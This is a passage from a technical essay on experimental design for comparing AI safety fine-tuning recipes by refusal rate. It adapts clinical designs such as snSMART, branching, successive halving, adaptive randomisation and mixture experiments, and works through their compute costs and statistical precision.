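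A unit's first result also decides whether it gets a second assignment, so luck affects which units enter the second stage. Suppose that models trained with A or B refuse 87% of harmful requests on average, and models trained with C refuse 92%. A model responds if it refuses at least 90% of 500 test prompts. Run noise has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and half of its variance stays with the unit from one stage to the next. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and ρ is 0.46. Among new units, 26% respond to A, 26% to B and 67% to C.

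The units that fail on C score 87.0% on average. If the team restored these units' original checkpoints and reran C with new seeds, the units would average 89.7%. The average would rise even though C had not improved, because some of the bad luck that made these units fail would not recur. This is called regression to the mean.

Units that fail on A are slightly harder than average. C works on 60% of them, compared with 67% of all units, and B works on 19%, compared with 26%. β_0 is therefore about 0.90 for C and 0.72 for B, so no single multiplier fits both exactly, even though the failed units are the same.

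The team should therefore compare the second-stage scores of units that failed on the same recipe and were then randomly assigned different recipes. Comparing a unit's second score with its own failing first score would count the rebound as an effect of the second recipe. A statistical model that includes the first scores can use both stages without this bias if it describes the scores correctly, because it then accounts for the scores that decided which units were re-randomised.

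### Published sample sizes for scores

The earlier sample sizes for scores, in the design with a placebo and two doses, come from Kidwell's slides for the FDA workshop. They are meant to give about an 80% probability that the credible interval for the difference between the low dose and placebo excludes zero.

| Scenario | Single-stage, frequentist | Single-stage, Bayesian | snSMART |
|---|---|---|---|
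| Base case | 50 | 46 | 31 |
| Stronger correlation between stages | 50 | 46 | 20 |
| More variance in the treatment estimates | 50 | 50 | 34 |

These numbers are probably per group rather than totals, although the slide does not specify which. The equivalent slide for yes-or-no outcomes gives sizes per group, and a trial that splits participants equally between three groups would normally have a total divisible by three, which none of these numbers is. If they are per group, the base case would need 93 participants in total in the snSMART, compared with 138 to 150 in a single-stage trial.

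The Bayesian single-stage column helps separate the benefit of the priors from that of the second stage. In the base case, the priors save 4 participants per group and the second stage saves another 15. The slide gives the saving as 15% to 60%, but the listed scenarios range from 32% to 60%, so the lower figure must come from other simulations.

As with yes-or-no outcomes, the snSMART may not save compute on training runs. If every unit goes through two stages, it needs 186 stages of training in the base case, which is more than the single-stage design needs, and 120 with the stronger correlation, which is fewer.

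Correlation between a unit's scores helps because researchers can compare the unit with itself, which cancels out the stable part of its score. If scores have variance σ², the difference between scores from two separate units on different configurations has variance 2σ². The difference between two scores from one unit has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This is 1.4σ² when ρ is 0.3 and 0.6σ² when ρ is 0.7, so the higher correlation gives the same precision with less than half as many comparisons.

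Strong correlation can be a drawback with yes-or-no outcomes because it lowers β_0 and makes second responses rarer, and because the analysis cannot use how close each unit came to passing.

Ordinary SMARTs show the same trade-off. *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens* gives the sample size as that of a standard two-group trial, multiplied by a factor below 1 for repeated measurements and a factor above 1 for the SMART design. When half the units respond and only the rest get a second random assignment, the design factor is 1.5, as in Turchetta and colleagues' formula. Adjusting for an earlier score from the same unit typically multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which is 0.64 when the correlation ρ is 0.6. The product is 0.96, so the two factors almost cancel out.

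A team that rolls back to one shared base model has no such correlation between a unit's two scores to use. Correlation from carry-over doesn't help either, because carry-over mixes the first configuration's effect into the second score.

### Simulating the power of a two-stage design

Sample size formulas cannot easily handle all of these features at once. *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* notes that the usual SMART calculators assume equal group sizes and the same response rate to every first treatment, and ignore dropout. It instead fits models to pilot trial data, simulates many trials from them, and counts how often the planned analysis finds the effect. The results were close to a standard calculator's for large effects but differed for small ones, because the effect in each simulated trial varied around the intended value.

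That procedure compares whole treatment strategies. An AI team can adapt the idea to an snSMART, with its own earlier training runs as the pilot data:

1. Set the true average score of each recipe, including a scenario in which all three are equal.
2. Give each simulated unit a permanent offset with standard deviation σ_unit, and assign it to a recipe at random in equal numbers.
3. Add a new offset with standard deviation σ_stage to get the model's true first-stage score.
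4. Simulate the test by drawing the number of prompts passed, out of m, from a binomial distribution with that score as the pass rate.
5. Apply the response rule to the measured score. Responders stop, and each non-responder gets one of the other two recipes at random.
6. For each non-responder, calculate a second true score from the new recipe's average, the unit's permanent offset, a new stage offset and any carry-over from the first recipe. Then simulate the test again.
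7. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real experiment, and record whether it declares a winner, which recipe that is, and the estimated scores.
8. Repeat thousands of times. With 1,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Power is the share of repeats in which the design picks the right winner. When the recipes are equal, the false positive rate is the share in which it declares any winner. If the scores are close to 100%, the team should add the offsets on the log-odds scale so that no simulated refusal rate exceeds 100%.

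For step 7, the snSMART package that Wang and colleagues describe can fit a joint stage model to scores as well as to yes-or-no outcomes. The team could start with these inputs:

| Input | Starting value | Other values to try |
|---|---|---|
| True average scores of A, B and C | 87%, 87%, 92% | 90% for all three |
| Run noise, σ_run | 4.4 points | 2.5 points; a third of runs scoring 8 points lower |
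| Share of run variance that stays with the unit | Half | None; 80% |
| Prompts per test, m | 500 | 100; 2,000 |
| Response rule | At least 90% | At least 85%; at least 95% |
| Carry-over | None | 3 points after every switch; 3 points only when C follows A |

The last carry-over setting is the most important one to try, because a boost that only C receives can make C win when the recipes are equally good.

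Before using the simulation, the team should switch off the second stage and check the results against known answers. With the starting values and four units per recipe, Fisher's exact test on the yes-or-no responses should find C better than A in about 6% of simulated experiments, and a t-test on the scores should do so in about 25%. About seven of the twelve units should fail the first stage.

σ_run matters most, and the team will usually have estimated it from few runs. A common precaution is to plan with a value that the true noise has only a 20% chance of exceeding. That value is about 2.1 times the estimate if the estimate comes from three runs of one recipe, and about 1.3 times if it comes from four runs each of three recipes. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise, so the precaution requires about 4.5 times as many runs in the first case and 1.7 times as many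 in the second.

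## Other designs for the same compute budget

An snSMART is useful when units are hard to replace. A team that can copy its saved models can use the same compute in other ways.

To compare the designs, suppose that training a base model takes K times as much compute as applying a recipe to it once. Assume that testing and copying take no compute, and that responders stop after the first stage. The twelve-unit example used twelve base models and 19 recipe applications, so it took as much compute as 12K + 19 applications.

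### Branching every base model

If K is 10, the example used 139 in compute. A single-stage design uses 11 per unit, so the same budget covers twelve units, which use 132, and the remaining 7 is not enough for another base model. The snSMART uses that 7 for second attempts, which gives it 58% more results for 5% more compute.

A team that can copy its base models does better by branching, which means training a base model, making three copies and applying A to one, B to another and C to the third. Each base model and its three copies then use 13 units of compute, so the budget covers ten base models, which give 30 results in ten matched sets. Branching yields more results than the snSMART for the same compute whenever K is above zero, because it divides the compute for each base model among three results, while the snSMART divides it between two at most.

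If K is zero, as it is for a team that already has plenty of base models, the example uses as much compute as 19 fresh single-stage runs. Each extra result from re-randomising then takes no less compute than a new run, and it can come only from a unit that has already failed.

Matching also makes each result more useful, because differences between base models cancel out, as they do for paired runs. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two recipes' average scores. It assumes that run noise is 4.4 points, that runs from the same base model share half of its variance, that there is no carry-over, and that each recipe helps every base model equally.

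| Design | Bought for 139 when K = 10 | Standard error (points) | Bought for 19 when K = 0 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 12 base models, 12 results | 3.1 | 19 base models, 19 results | 2.5 |
| snSMART | 12 base models, 19 results | 2.1 | 12 base models, 19 results | 2.1 |
| Branching | 10 base models, 30 results | 1.4 | 6 base models, 18 results | 1.8 |

Branching also helps with yes-or-no outcomes. If recipe A works in 90% of runs and C in 30%, Fisher's exact test has 16% power with four separate runs of each. With ten base models, each branched into both recipes, an exact test on the models where only one recipe works has about 58% power.

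Each unit has one potential outcome for every treatment, and researchers can observe at most one of them. The statistician Paul Holland called this limit "the fundamental problem of causal inference" (cited in Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, in *Challenges in Statistics*). Crossover trials partly get round it, but Kidwell notes that they need a washout period. Branching needs no washout and has no order effects, because each copy gets only one recipe. It does not remove run noise, though, so one matched set is still weak evidence.

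A branched experiment with 30 results still has only ten independent base models. If the recipes' effects differ between base models with a standard deviation of σ_int, and each fine-tuning run adds fresh noise of σ_stage, the most efficient number of copies per recipe is:

r = (σ_stage / σ_int) × √(K/3)

When K is 10 and the two kinds of variation are equal, this is 1.8, so the team might make two copies of each of eight base models for each recipe. If it cares about only one base model, it should train that model once and spend the other 129 on fine-tuning, which gives 43 runs of each recipe.

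### Where re-randomising keeps an advantage

Published sample sizes suggest that branching does not always use less compute than an snSMART. In the snSMART package's guide, a trial of three treatments with response rates of 70%, 50% and 25% needs 34 units per treatment for 80% power, or 102 in all. About 53 would fail the first stage, so the trial would use 102K + 155 in compute. The single-stage formula gives 72 units per treatment. Branching would need about 72 base models if they were all equally hard, and would use 72K + 216. The snSMART therefore uses less compute if K is below about 2.

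That break-even point is too favourable to the snSMART. The guide's priors already put the best treatment ahead of the runner-up, 65% to 55%, and the same priors would reduce the number of base models that branching needs. The calculation also uses a linkage parameter for responders as an input, so it seems to count their second readings. If those readings use compute, the break-even point falls to about K = 0.4.

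Re-randomising has a clearer advantage when a team cannot copy its units. A company that fine-tunes a model through another developer's service may be unable to save the weights or return to an earlier version. An AI agent that has worked with a particular group of people cannot be copied together with those people. These cases resemble the one the snSMART was designed for, although carry-over is still a problem.

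Failed models are also worth keeping when the first stage takes a lot of compute. Suppose applying a recipe from the start takes 10 units of compute and a short repair takes 1. Repairing the seven failed models once each would take 7 units, and starting again with another recipe would take 70. From the repairs, the team can learn what to do after a failure, which it cannot learn by branching the base models alone. It cannot learn which recipe is best from the start, because the two stages differ in length. Even for choosing a repair, the team would usually do better to copy each failed model and try every repair on it. Re-randomising is better if the repairs also take a lot of compute and the team wants results from as many failed models as possible.

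### Dropping the worst recipe at an interim analysis

Another way to save compute is to stop spending it on recipes that are doing badly. Chao and colleagues designed a rule for removing one treatment from an snSMART partway through. The source code, *R/group_seq.R*, shows how it works:

1. Fit the joint stage model to the results so far, and calculate each treatment's probability of having the highest response rate and of having the lowest.
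2. If one treatment's probability of being the best exceeds a first threshold, drop whichever of the others is most likely to be the worst.
3. If no treatment passes that threshold, drop one only if its probability of being the worst exceeds a second threshold.

Later patients then start on one of the two remaining treatments. In the package guide's example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.4. Treatment C passes the 0.5 threshold, and the rule drops A. The final analysis of the full dataset estimates response rates of 30% for A, 47% for B and 68% for C, so dropping A was right.

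The second threshold, 0.4, is low. With three equally good treatments, each has a one in three chance of being the worst, so little evidence is needed to pass it. It can also trigger an error in the code. If two treatments both pass it, the function adds their numbers, so A (1) and B (2) become C (3), and the team would then drop C, the one treatment the rule meant to keep. A threshold of 0.5 or more avoids this, because two treatments cannot both have a probability above 0.5 of being the worst.

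The gain from dropping a treatment is moderate. If ARAMIS dropped one of its three drugs after 45 of its 90 patients, the other 45 would be split between the remaining two. Each would get 37 or 38 first-stage patients instead of 30, which would cut the standard error of its response rate by about 11%. Chao and colleagues report from simulations that the design still estimates response rates efficiently and without bias, especially the higher ones. They also found that stricter thresholds control the risk of dropping an effective treatment.

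The risk of dropping the best treatment depends heavily on the number of early results. Suppose the best treatment works in 50% of units and the other two in 25%, and researchers drop the one with the fewest first-stage responses, breaking ties at random. With 15 results per treatment, as in the ARAMIS interim analysis, they would drop the best one about 2% of the time. With two runs of each recipe, the safety team would do so 17% of the time. In return, the two remaining recipes would get five runs each instead of four.

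Dropping recipes early also distorts the estimates in an experiment this small. Suppose a recipe works in half of all runs, and the team drops it if its first two runs both fail but otherwise gives it two more. A quarter of the time, the team drops it with an estimate of 0%, and the rest of the time its estimate averages 58%. The overall average is 44%, below the true 50%, but a team that looks only at the recipes it kept will overestimate them on average. It can get a fair estimate by rerunning the chosen recipe with new seeds and counting only the new runs.

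### Successive halving

Machine learning researchers often have dozens of candidate settings and only enough compute to train a few models fully. Successive halving trains all the candidates briefly, keeps the better half, trains those for longer, and repeats until one is left. With eight recipes applied to one shared base model, it goes as follows:

| Round | Recipes still in | Trained up to | Compute added |
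|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 of a full run | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | Full run | 0.5 |

The total is 2.5 full applications instead of 8, so the team could try about three times as many recipes with the same compute. The saving nearly disappears if every recipe needs its own base model. With K at 10, eight recipes would take the compute of 82.5 full applications instead of 88.

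Successive halving relies on early scores to predict final ones. If the two have a correlation of r and follow a joint normal distribution, the early scores put a random pair of recipes in the right order with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is 86% when r is 0.9, but only 67% when r is 0.5. The recipe that would win after full training has to survive three cuts, and each cut is another chance to drop it by mistake. Recipes that need half the training run to take effect are most at risk, since they may lose in the first round to one that improves quickly and then stalls.

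Run noise causes mistakes even if the early scores are a good guide on average. With one run per recipe and a run noise of 4.4 points, a recipe that is truly 5 points better scores lower than the other recipe 21% of the time.

Safety problems may be especially hard to predict from early scores. In the insecure-code experiments in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models were not yet misaligned at step 8, so a team ranking recipes then would have had almost no evidence to use. A team can check its own case with little compute by training a few recipes to the end and comparing their early and final rankings.

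The team can avoid the problem by finishing every run and halving the number of recipes after each round. With 48 runs and eight recipes, it could run each recipe twice, then the best four another four times each, and the best two another eight times each. The two finalists would have 14 runs each, compared with 6 if the team split the runs evenly. The team could still drop the best recipe after its first two runs, so this version suits a search among many recipes better than a choice between three.

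### Response-adaptive randomisation

Instead of dropping a treatment, researchers can make it less likely to be assigned. Response-adaptive randomisation updates the assignment probabilities as results arrive. The most common version, Thompson sampling, uses the posterior probability that each treatment is the best. Researchers usually soften it with a constant c between 0 and 1:

probability of assigning treatment a = ρ_a^c / Σ ρ^c

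Here ρ_a is the posterior probability that treatment a is the best, and the sum runs over all treatments. If c is 0, every treatment is equally likely to be assigned, and if c is 1, treatment a is assigned with probability ρ_a.

After the first stage of the twelve-unit example, with uniform priors, C has an 83% chance of being the best recipe, and A and B have about 9% each. The next run would go to C with probability 83% if c is 1, and 61% if c is 0.5. This is a strong shift toward C, given that the gap is not statistically significant by Fisher's test.

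Researchers therefore begin with a burn-in period of equal randomisation and limit the assignment probabilities. *Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine* describes a trial that waits for 500 patients before its first update. It suspends a treatment whose assignment probability falls below 0.1, and lets it return if later results raise the probability. With c at 1, that rule would suspend both A and B after twelve runs.

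#### Adapting a SMART

A trial with two stages needs more care, because the treatment with the best early results may not belong to the best sequence. I-SPY2.2, the breast cancer trial, deals with this by judging each first treatment by the best sequence that begins with it. The outcome is whether any cancer remains at surgery. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2026) sets out the procedure:

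1. Give every response rate in the trial a uniform prior, and update it with the results so far.
2. Draw a large number of sets of response rates from the posterior. For each set, calculate the success rate of every whole sequence and find the best one.
3. Take the share of draws in which the best sequence begins with a given treatment as that treatment's probability of being the best.
4. Convert these shares into assignment probabilities with the formula above.
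5. For patients who need a second treatment, repeat the calculation with their first treatment fixed.

Each scenario had 5,000 simulated trials of 200 patients, with two first treatments and three second ones. Assignment probabilities were equal until the 20th patient enrolled, and could then vary between 0.05 and 0.95. In the scenario most likely to mislead, one first treatment works in 40% of patients and the other in 30%, but the second treatments work much better after the weaker one. The best sequence starting with the weaker treatment succeeds in 71% of patients, against 56% for the best sequence starting with the stronger one. The probability of assigning the weaker treatment first fell below one half, then rose as second-stage results came in.

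| Result in that scenario | Equal randomisation | Adaptive, c = 0.5 | Adaptive, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial identifies the best sequence | 63.5% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Patients with no cancer left at surgery | 59.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Patients whose treatment fits the best sequence | 24.4% | 33.0% | 37.7% |

In a scenario without such an interaction, the chance of identifying the best sequence rose only from 48.7% to 52.4%, even with c at 1. These are modest gains for a trial with 200 patients. With twelve runs, a sensible burn-in would leave almost none to allocate adaptively.

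#### Bias in the final estimates

Adaptive randomisation tends to make final estimates too low. If a good treatment does badly early on by chance, few later patients get it, so there is little new data to correct the low estimate. An estimate that starts too high is more likely to be corrected, because many later patients get that treatment. In the scenario without an interaction, the best sequence had a true success rate of 66.0%. The ordinary estimate averaged 65.9% with equal randomisation but 63.5% with adaptive randomisation at c = 1. A weighted estimate reduced the bias to 1.4 points, and in another scenario the bias shrank when the trial had 1,000 patients.

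Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, explain why the weights are needed. After adaptive randomisation, the usual estimates may not be normally distributed even in a large trial, so the standard intervals can be wrong. They choose the weights to restore normality. Their simulations, based on real SMARTs, suggest that Thompson sampling can improve patients' results without making the final comparisons less efficient. The argument for normality relies on large samples, so it offers little reassurance with a dozen runs.

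Weighting does not correct for response rates that change during the trial. In the I-SPY2.2 simulations, such trends did not make the trial worse at finding the best sequence, but the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. AI experiments can also drift if a team changes its training software, data pipeline or grader partway through. If the new software is better, the favourite recipe would benefit most because it gets most of the later runs. The team can avoid this by freezing its tools or by running all the recipes in equal numbers at each point in time.

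Adaptive randomisation is also harder to justify for training runs than for patients. Its main ethical benefit is that more patients get the better treatment during the trial, and an AI team gets a similar benefit only if it plans to use the models. It also takes longer, because a team that could run twelve fine-tuning jobs in parallel has to wait for early results before it can adapt the later ones.

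### Choosing proxy runs for data mixtures

The designs so far treat recipes as separate options. When recipes are blends of the same ingredients, a run on one blend also provides evidence about the others. The main example is pretraining data, where developers decide how to split a fixed token budget among web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. They often train many small proxy models on different mixtures and use the results to choose a mixture for a large model.

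Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply a method that statisticians developed for products such as foods and chemicals. If x₁ to x₁₇ are the shares of 17 data sources, which must add up to 1, the predicted loss (prediction error) is:

loss = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j

The first sum covers each source separately. The second covers every pair, and a negative β_ij means the two sources work better together than their separate effects suggest. The model has 17 single terms and 136 pair terms.

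They used RegMix, an existing dataset of 512 proxy models, to fit a version of this model that drops weak terms. Each proxy model has 1 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens with a random mixture. Scientific papers, legal opinions and code looked unhelpful on their own but lowered the loss when combined with web text. A team that compares safety recipes one at a time would miss this kind of interaction.

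The fitted model also ranked mixtures well for larger models. Among 64 unseen mixtures, tested on models with 1 billion parameters, it put 93.7% of pairs in the right order. Small proxy runs can therefore be reliable, at least for general prediction error. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxy runs tend to be inaccurate when developers also optimise for harder skills such as mathematics and code, because the models have not trained for long enough. Safety behaviour may also be hard to predict from such small runs.

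Mao and Du then asked whether choosing the mixtures better would reduce the number of proxy runs. They searched for sets of mixtures that minimise the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, balancing a version of the model with pair terms and one without. Most shares in the resulting designs are 0, one half or 1, so many runs train on a single source or an even split between two. Under the model with pair terms, random designs of the same size had about 12 to 14 times the prediction variance of these designs.

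The saving in runs was much smaller. In 1,000 simulated experiments at each size, the chosen designs needed about 350 runs to rank mixtures as well as the original 512 did. The paper reports a saving of about 25%, although going from 512 runs to 350 would save nearly a third. Random designs are probably at less of a disadvantage here because ranking mixtures takes less precision than predicting their exact losses.

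The simulation favours the new designs because it generates its data from the same kind of model they are built to estimate. A real loss surface could have thresholds or more complicated interactions, and a model trained only on emails may not behave as the formula predicts. Mao and Du acknowledge this. They also assume that every mixture is feasible and that all proxy runs use the same amount of compute.

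The safety team could use the same method on a small scale if A, B and C were three kinds of refusal data. With three ingredients the model has only six terms, so twelve runs would allow two on each pure recipe and two on each even blend of two ingredients. This would show whether any blend beats its ingredients, but it would compare the pure recipes less precisely. The variance of the estimated gap between A and C would be 0.8 to 1.0 times the variance of a single run, compared with 0.5 times if the team ran each pure recipe four times.

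### Comparing the designs

In the table, n is the number of units and p is the average first-stage response rate. The compute figures assume three recipes unless stated otherwise.

| Design | Cost | Number of units | Main assumption | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | n(K + 1) | 12 for a budget of 139 with K = 10 | Units are independent | Which recipe is best? |
| snSMART | n(K + 2 − p) | 12 for the same budget | No carry-over, and a first failure affects later responses in a way the model can describe | Which recipe is best, if units are scarce and cannot be copied? |
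| Branching | n(K + 3) | 10 for the same budget | Copies are cheap, and the base models resemble those the team will use | Which recipe is best on the same base models? |
| Ordinary SMART | n(K + 2 − p) if only non-responders continue | Usually hundreds; a median of 360 in completed trials | The second-stage options are the ones the team would really choose between | What should follow a failure? |
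| snSMART with interim dropping | Similar to the snSMART | 90 planned in ARAMIS, with an interim analysis at 45 | Early results are enough to identify a poor recipe | Which of the remaining recipes is best? |
| Successive halving | K + 2.5 for eight recipes on one base model | One run per recipe | Early scores predict final scores | Which of many recipes deserves a full run? |
| Response-adaptive SMART | Similar to an ordinary SMART, but slower if runs could be parallel | 200 in the main I-SPY2.2 simulations | Response rates do not drift over time | Which sequence is best, if units should also get good treatment during the trial? |
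| Optimal mixture design | One small proxy run per mixture, plus a full-size run | About 350 proxy runs for 17 data sources | Rankings carry over from small models to large ones, and pair effects are enough to describe the blend | What proportions should the team mix? |
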